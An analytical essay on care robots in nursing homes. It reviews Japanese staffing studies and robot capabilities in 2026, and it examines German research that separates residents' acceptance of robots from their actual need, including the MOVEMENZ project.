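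Larger and better-managed homes buy more robots, so simply comparing homes with and without them would mislead. The economists instead relied on the fact that some prefectures planned to subsidise more robots per home than others, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local staffing. The subsidy typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. They estimated that adopting robots led to 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses, and that managers were less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

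The whole increase was in non-regular staff, who have flexible contracts and fewer benefits and often work part-time. The survey did not record hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-time ones would show up as having more staff, although its residents got no more care. It is also hard to believe that a few subsidised bed monitors enlarged a workforce by a quarter, especially as the simple comparison gave only 3 to 8 per cent more staff. I take the study as fairly good evidence against large job losses in these homes, and as weak evidence that residents received more care. All the homes were non-profit, and a company under pressure from its shareholders might use the same robots differently.

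The results also bear on two economic claims in the 2017 paper. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely above the average minimum wage of 902, yet a quarter of the homes had robots. Low pay therefore need not keep robots out. This doesn't refute the claim that low pay protects jobs, because subsidies helped and most of the robots monitored people instead of doing a carer's manual work. The homes with robots were also more likely to have hired immigrants, perhaps because homes short of staff try both, although the economists found no sign that one caused the other.

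Robots may also put pressure on better-trained staff. In an earlier version of the study, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses, which they interpreted as a sign that the work had become less burdensome. The drop could equally reflect the pressure on medium-skilled workers that Decker, Fischer and Ott expected. The summary of the 2026 version no longer mentions this finding.

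Results from surveys in 2020 and 2022 are more modest and perhaps more believable. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found that staff numbers and retention rose with the number of robots, and that carers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. In a Cato Institute brief, they report that doubling the number of monitoring robots was associated with 3 per cent more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people per home. Homes with more robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bed sores, but robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and well-run homes might be more likely both to buy robots and to prevent bed sores.

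Robots have mixed effects on workload. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced the psychological burden, and 32 per cent said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. The economists count the saved visits as a benefit, but residents who were awake may have lost human contact, as Sparrow and Sparrow predicted. Robots also create work, because someone has to maintain them, deal with faults and help residents use them.

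German care providers also seem to favour monitoring technology over robots. GKV-Spitzenverband, the association of statutory health insurers, summed up its first nationwide survey of long-term care in the title *Pflege-Monitoring ja, Roboter nein* ("care monitoring yes, robots no", 2026).

### What robots can do in 2026

The 2017 paper assumed that robots would struggle in surroundings that could not be standardised. That was still broadly right at the start of 2026. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots could navigate well enough for commercial use, but most household tasks that involve handling objects were still at the laboratory stage. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. The main obstacle was that few could cope with objects and rooms they had not been trained on.

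Robots have improved quickly since then. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on five robot benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. In Huh, Gu and colleagues' *HomeBody* (2026), a humanoid robot guided by a general-purpose AI model tidied a kitchen it had never seen and fetched medicine for someone who had forgotten it. Neither task required training in that kitchen. Designers of care robots have long promised machines that can fetch things for people at home.

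Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven these abilities are. AI models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, with five practice attempts at each. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, and Astra played the right tune on a toy piano every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine. Dressing or washing a frail person also involves soft materials, and the person may move or be in pain.

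Robotic lifting has advanced less than the headlines suggest. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026) describes AIREC, a robot that moved a 15-kilogram dummy from a bed to a wheelchair in a laboratory without human help. The dummy's wrists and knees were loosely tied, and the robot's shoulders are too weak for people over about 50 kilograms. Lifting strength alone is not new, since Decker's 2017 slides list a system for lifting people of up to 80 kilograms. *人形机器人展“武艺” 护理机器人亮“绝活”* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京日报, describes a prototype that can carry 90 kilograms and lifted a grown man at a competition in a retirement community. He was a cooperative volunteer, and a confused resident who grabs the bed rail would be much harder to lift.

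For now, the most practical robots on a ward are still those that carry things. The German project MuRoC is developing one for nursing wards that can also interact with patients, according to idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026). In ntv's *In Zukunft heißt es vielleicht* (2026), the Munich robotics professor Alexander König expects no major breakthrough before 2036. He gave that interview in August, before most of the gains that Playground measured, so a breakthrough may come sooner than he expects.

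The interview's headline raises the possibility that people will one day have to choose between a robot and no care at all. Many would understandably choose the robot. But better robots alone would not refute the 2017 paper, because its authors expected robots to remain a limited option even after engineers had solved the technical problems. That prediction depends on what residents, relatives and carers are willing to accept as care.

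## Does acceptance of a care robot show that it is needed?

Researchers can learn what residents, relatives and carers will accept by asking them or by watching what they do when a robot arrives. People accept a technology in this sense if they approve of it or use it. Their acceptance does not show that the technology is acceptable, meaning that it deserves approval for reasons people can defend, or that anybody needs it.

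Decker uses the first two terms and distinguishes between them. Weinberger and Decker (2015), in *Technische Unterstützung für Menschen mit Demenz?*, give the example of a family who have to check a tablet to find out where a relative with dementia has gone. The family may dislike this and merely put up with it, but the arrangement can still be acceptable if it is fair to ask this of them and it meets a need in the relative's care.

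Weinberger, an engineer at ITAS, and Decker are less careful about need. Their German word, *Bedarf*, can mean either what a person lacks or market demand, and they switch between the two meanings. In a nursing home the two can differ. A resident who sits alone all afternoon needs company whether or not anyone will pay for it, and a manufacturer can sell the home a robot that none of the residents needs.

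### What the acceptance studies measured

Around 2010, most empirical research on care robots was about acceptance. Meyer's German study *Mein Freund der Roboter* ("My friend the robot", 2011) combined a survey with interviews and found that more than half of older people approved of service robots. They most liked small floor-cleaning machines, were lukewarm about health monitoring and fitness coaching, and ranked robots for care and communication near the bottom. Interviewees clearly rejected robots that would replace human workers, and they feared being shut in and left alone with a robot. Approval of service robots in general is therefore poor evidence of approval for robots in nursing. The German health insurers' 2026 survey suggests a similar order of preference among care providers.

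Residents and staff may also accept robots for different reasons. In 2009, Broadbent and colleagues surveyed about 30 residents and about 30 staff of a retirement home. The residents wanted a robot that could put them through to the doctor, remind them to take their medicine and help them out of a chair. The staff wanted help with their own jobs, such as reminding residents to drink and taking them to meals. A home that bought the robot the staff wanted could still truthfully report that both groups favoured robots. No robot was present during the survey. The respondents preferred a silver one about 1.30 metres tall, with arms, legs and a head, although most people in other surveys of the time did not want robots to look human.

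The German project WiMi-Care tested two robots in a care home for 14 days. One, a driverless vehicle, carried goods and noticeably eased the staff's work. The other offered water to residents, who let it speak to them and took a glass if they wanted one. Residents with mild dementia dealt with it especially easily. But when researchers interviewed residents about using such technology in their home in future, the residents never seriously engaged with the idea. The researchers themselves saw the shortness of the trial as a problem. A resident who takes a glass from a robot is evidently not afraid of it, but she may not want it to stay, and she may not have been short of water or of someone to bring it.

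### Does an ageing population need robots?

Decker led a short study of whether assessments of care robots had started from the technology rather than from need. The study, *ITA-Monitoring „Serviceroboter in Pflegearrangements“* (Krings, Böhle and colleagues, 2012), which he co-wrote, was part of a search for new research topics for the German research ministry. The search was supposed to admit only topics that combined a technical solution with a social need, and the team conceded that robotics had not fully met this condition. Outside experts still rated the topic very urgent, but complained that nearly all earlier assessments were "technology push", meaning that they started from what robots could do. The ministry therefore asked for a study that would test this complaint and, if it was right, develop questions starting from need. The complaint also applied to Decker's own 2011 framework.

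The usual case for care robots is that more people will need care as the population ages, there will be too few carers, and robots will have to fill the gap. Krings and colleagues agree that more people will need care. Germany had 2.25 million people in need of care in 2007, and the projections they cite for 2050 range from 3.3 to 4.4 million, depending on how healthy people remain in old age. They dispute the rest of the argument because it is based on the assumption that only the population will change. Relatives and other unpaid helpers provided about two thirds of care, and how much they can do depends on working hours, incomes and ways of life. The number of trainees in elder care had risen from 13,869 to 23,684 in five years. Well over half of qualified geriatric nurses were still in the occupation, or had returned to it, 15 years after their training.

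The 2012 projection has turned out far too low. Germany's Federal Statistical Office counted almost 5.7 million people in need of care at the end of 2023. Ageing explains only part of the increase, because a 2017 reform widened the legal definition of who needs care, which helped people with dementia in particular. The argument has still held up rather well, since politicians changed the measured need faster than birth and death rates could.

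The staffing forecasts also depend on more than demography. In 2024 the same office projected that Germany would be short of 690,000 nurses and carers in 2049 if only population ageing changed the size of the workforce, and 280,000 if the profession kept growing as it had in the 2010s. The difference supports Krings and colleagues, though even the smaller shortage is very large. They suggest jobs that are easier to combine with caring for a parent, new forms of housing and more help among neighbours, but they do not calculate how much these would reduce the shortage. Their argument shows that an ageing population does not by itself make robots necessary, but it leaves open whether Germany can do without them.

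They also criticize acceptance research. They praise Meyer for distinguishing carefully between kinds of robot and for asking users instead of engineers. But they think she was mainly interested in how to raise acceptance among people who need care. She concluded by listing factors that promote it and proposed a code of conduct that would make social robots polite, patient and discreet. In their view, researchers who take this approach treat the arrival of the robots as settled and look for ways to win consent.

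This criticism is a little unfair to Meyer, who reported the refusals plainly and concluded that robots should not replace human labour. It is stronger as a point about method. A researcher who asks old people about robots will learn which robots they dislike least, but not whether they would have preferred a later supper or a longer walk.

Krings and colleagues therefore propose starting from the care arrangement, the whole set of people, institutions, places and tools through which someone is cared for. They take the concept from the social researchers Blinkert and Klie, who examine who provides care, how much, where, and how paid and unpaid help mix. Technology is already part of such arrangements, and the car is probably as important to home care as any medical device. New technology can also move work from one person to another. With remote monitoring, for example, a daughter may end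 up taking measurements that a nurse used to take. A survey of patients would therefore miss the burden that a robot they like may place on someone else.

### Looking for needs in one nursing home

The project MOVEMENZ tried this approach. Weinberger, Krings and colleagues (2018) describe its methods and results in *Mobiles, selbstbestimmtes Leben von Menschen mit Demenz im Quartier*, which appeared in a volume that Decker co-edited. The team wanted to know whether technology could help people with dementia move about, both inside a nursing home and in the streets around it. They had no particular device in mind. They defined assistive technology as anything from walking sticks and handrails to electronic systems, so robots were only one possibility.

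They chose a home in the centre of a small town of about 5,000 people in southern Germany. Nearly all of its roughly 50 residents were between 84 and 95 years old, and most had middle- or late-stage dementia. The average stay was 1.8 years. The home called itself an "open house", where residents could come and go, but to leave, they had to get through a heavy door or find the lift, and then pass the reception desk. The home had no garden of its own.

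Four or five researchers first spent two weeks there, observing for more than 70 hours in total. They watched from morning to evening in the corridors, the dining room and the surrounding streets, but not in residents' bedrooms. Some carers felt that the researchers were checking up on them, and trust came slowly. The team turned their notes into hypotheses, which they put to the people concerned. They interviewed six residents, managers of the home and the mayor, and held separate group discussions with staff, volunteers and relatives. The interviewers asked about needs in general before they mentioned technology.

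Much of the immobility observed among residents came from a shortage of staff time. Carers used wheelchairs to move residents who could have walked with a frame, because walking took longer. One carer recalled that staff had at some point restrained a woman for lack of time, although she could still walk well if someone went with her. At night a single carer looked after all 50 residents. Some residents rang the bell every few minutes because they wanted company, and the staff found nothing wrong and took longer and longer to come.

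The plan to open up the neighbourhood failed. The mayor called relations between the home and the town excellent, but admitted that hardly anyone used anything in the playground for older people except the benches. Only one person from the neighbourhood agreed to be interviewed, so the team could not hold its planned group discussion and dropped this part of the project. The team had also expected residents to want to go out much more than they did. For these residents, the neighbourhood extended no more than about 150 metres from the door.

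The residents could still have needed to go out. A former director of the home told the researchers that residents very much wanted to be outdoors but feared falling or getting lost. He also thought that institutions train their residents to stay in. If he was right, the home had partly caused their weak wish to go out, and a survey of wishes would have recorded the effect of poor care as a lack of need. Residents also said that they stayed in because their families worried, but the relatives in the discussion group thought it important that residents could still go out alone, even if something might happen to them.

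These contradictions are a good reason to study the whole arrangement. The provider's innovation centre, which had helped choose the home, described it as an open house with plenty of programmes for movement, but the carers did not recognise this description. The team would have missed this disagreement if they had spoken only to the centre.

### From nineteen ideas to three

The team then held four workshops. It described situations from the home to technology developers, who came up with 19 ideas. Some were clearly robots, such as a robot dog for walks outdoors and a care trolley that would come when called. Others were simpler, such as a symbol that lights up when a resident gets near her own room. Carers judged the ideas, the developers revised them, and three remained.

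The first was a walking frame with sensors that measure steps, pressure and posture. A small screen would turn green when the user walked well, or a voice would ask her to take bigger steps. The second was the "bumblebee", a miniature drone that would follow a resident outdoors, tell the staff where she was and show her the way back. The third was a group of wheelchairs that could follow a single carer. It was a response to what the team had seen when a carer took residents out to the terrace one at a time, making four trips and explaining the same thing on each.

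Carers, developers and a round table of experts in law, ethics, nursing science and other fields raised sensible doubts about these ideas. A person who has walked bent over for years might fall if a machine prompted her to stand up straight. They also asked whether the frame would make residents move when they did not want to, and whether it would replace staff.

The way the team narrowed down the list is harder to defend. The carers found some ideas especially valuable, but these turned out to be products already on the market that nobody in the home had heard of. The team removed them because there was nothing left to develop. That makes sense for a development project, but if the aim is to meet a need, a product that carers want and can already buy is the best possible result, and the home should have been the first to hear about it. The bumblebee stayed on the list, although it was by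 far the most visionary of the three and served a wish to go out that was weaker than the team had expected.

The project also could not conclude that the home needed no new technology, because the ministry's call for proposals had required a focus on technical solutions. This limited demand pull from the start to demands that a device might meet. Weinberger and Decker acknowledge that many of the needs they found were of another kind, especially those caused by cost pressure and low staffing. They passed these to the round table, which was to draw up options for politicians and the public.

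### Can people say what they need?

Although the project was about people with dementia, they had the least say in it. The managers of the home selected the only six residents they thought could manage an interview. None of the six named a definite need. Two could not imagine technical help at all and one said he needed none, while the others reacted cautiously but favourably to suggestions such as help with finding the way back from a walk. Weinberger and Decker conclude that such interviews yield little, because people in the later stages of dementia find it hard to think about hypothetical situations. When the team discussed what would be acceptable, relatives, carers and volunteers had to speak for the people with dementia.

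That is a serious weakness in an approach that makes acceptability depend on everyone in the arrangement. One woman in the volunteer group wanted the home to be able to locate residents who tend to wander off. Some relatives liked the idea of satellite tracking. Another said the word "surveillance" made her hair stand on end, but she was unsure what she would decide if her mother's condition got worse. None of them could say whether the residents would mind.

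Healthy relatives also found it hard to picture any technology they did not already know until the moderators offered examples. Decker, Weinberger and Krings (2017), in *Imagined technology futures in demand-oriented technology assessment*, report that people in the care arrangement usually described their needs in non-technical terms. Once developers took part, these people began to imagine particular devices and to judge whether they would want them. Decker and his colleagues count this as a success of the method, but it also means that the engineers' ideas again shaped the outcome when needs were turned into products. The process still differed from technology push, because the developers were responding to scenes from an actual ward, but the difference is smaller than the contrast between the two terms suggests.

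Weinberger and Decker also expect a technology developed in this way to have a head start in acceptability and a better chance of establishing itself in the care market. They add that the round table helps people open up to the technical options by taking up their other worries. These hopes sound rather like the acceptance research of 2011. There is nothing wrong with wanting useful devices to sell, but sales would again measure acceptance, this time by the people who pay, and could not confirm that the team had identified the needs correctly.

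MOVEMENZ could not test this, because it ended with specifications for devices that nobody had yet built. It also covered only one home, whose director changed twice during the project. The provider considered the home a normal case, and its residents were about as old as those in the provider's other homes, so it is fairly typical of one organisation in one part of Germany. A city home with younger residents and a garden might have produced a different list.

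A better test would combine the observation in MOVEMENZ with the trial in WiMi-Care. In both projects, residents had little to say about technology they might use one day, but the researchers learned a lot by watching them. A team could first observe what is missing on a ward, then introduce a simple prototype for several months and watch whether residents use it, avoid it or forget it. A comparison ward should get non-technical help, such as an extra carer for an hour each afternoon to walk with people. If residents there walked more and rang the bell less, the home would have good reason to doubt that it needed the device.
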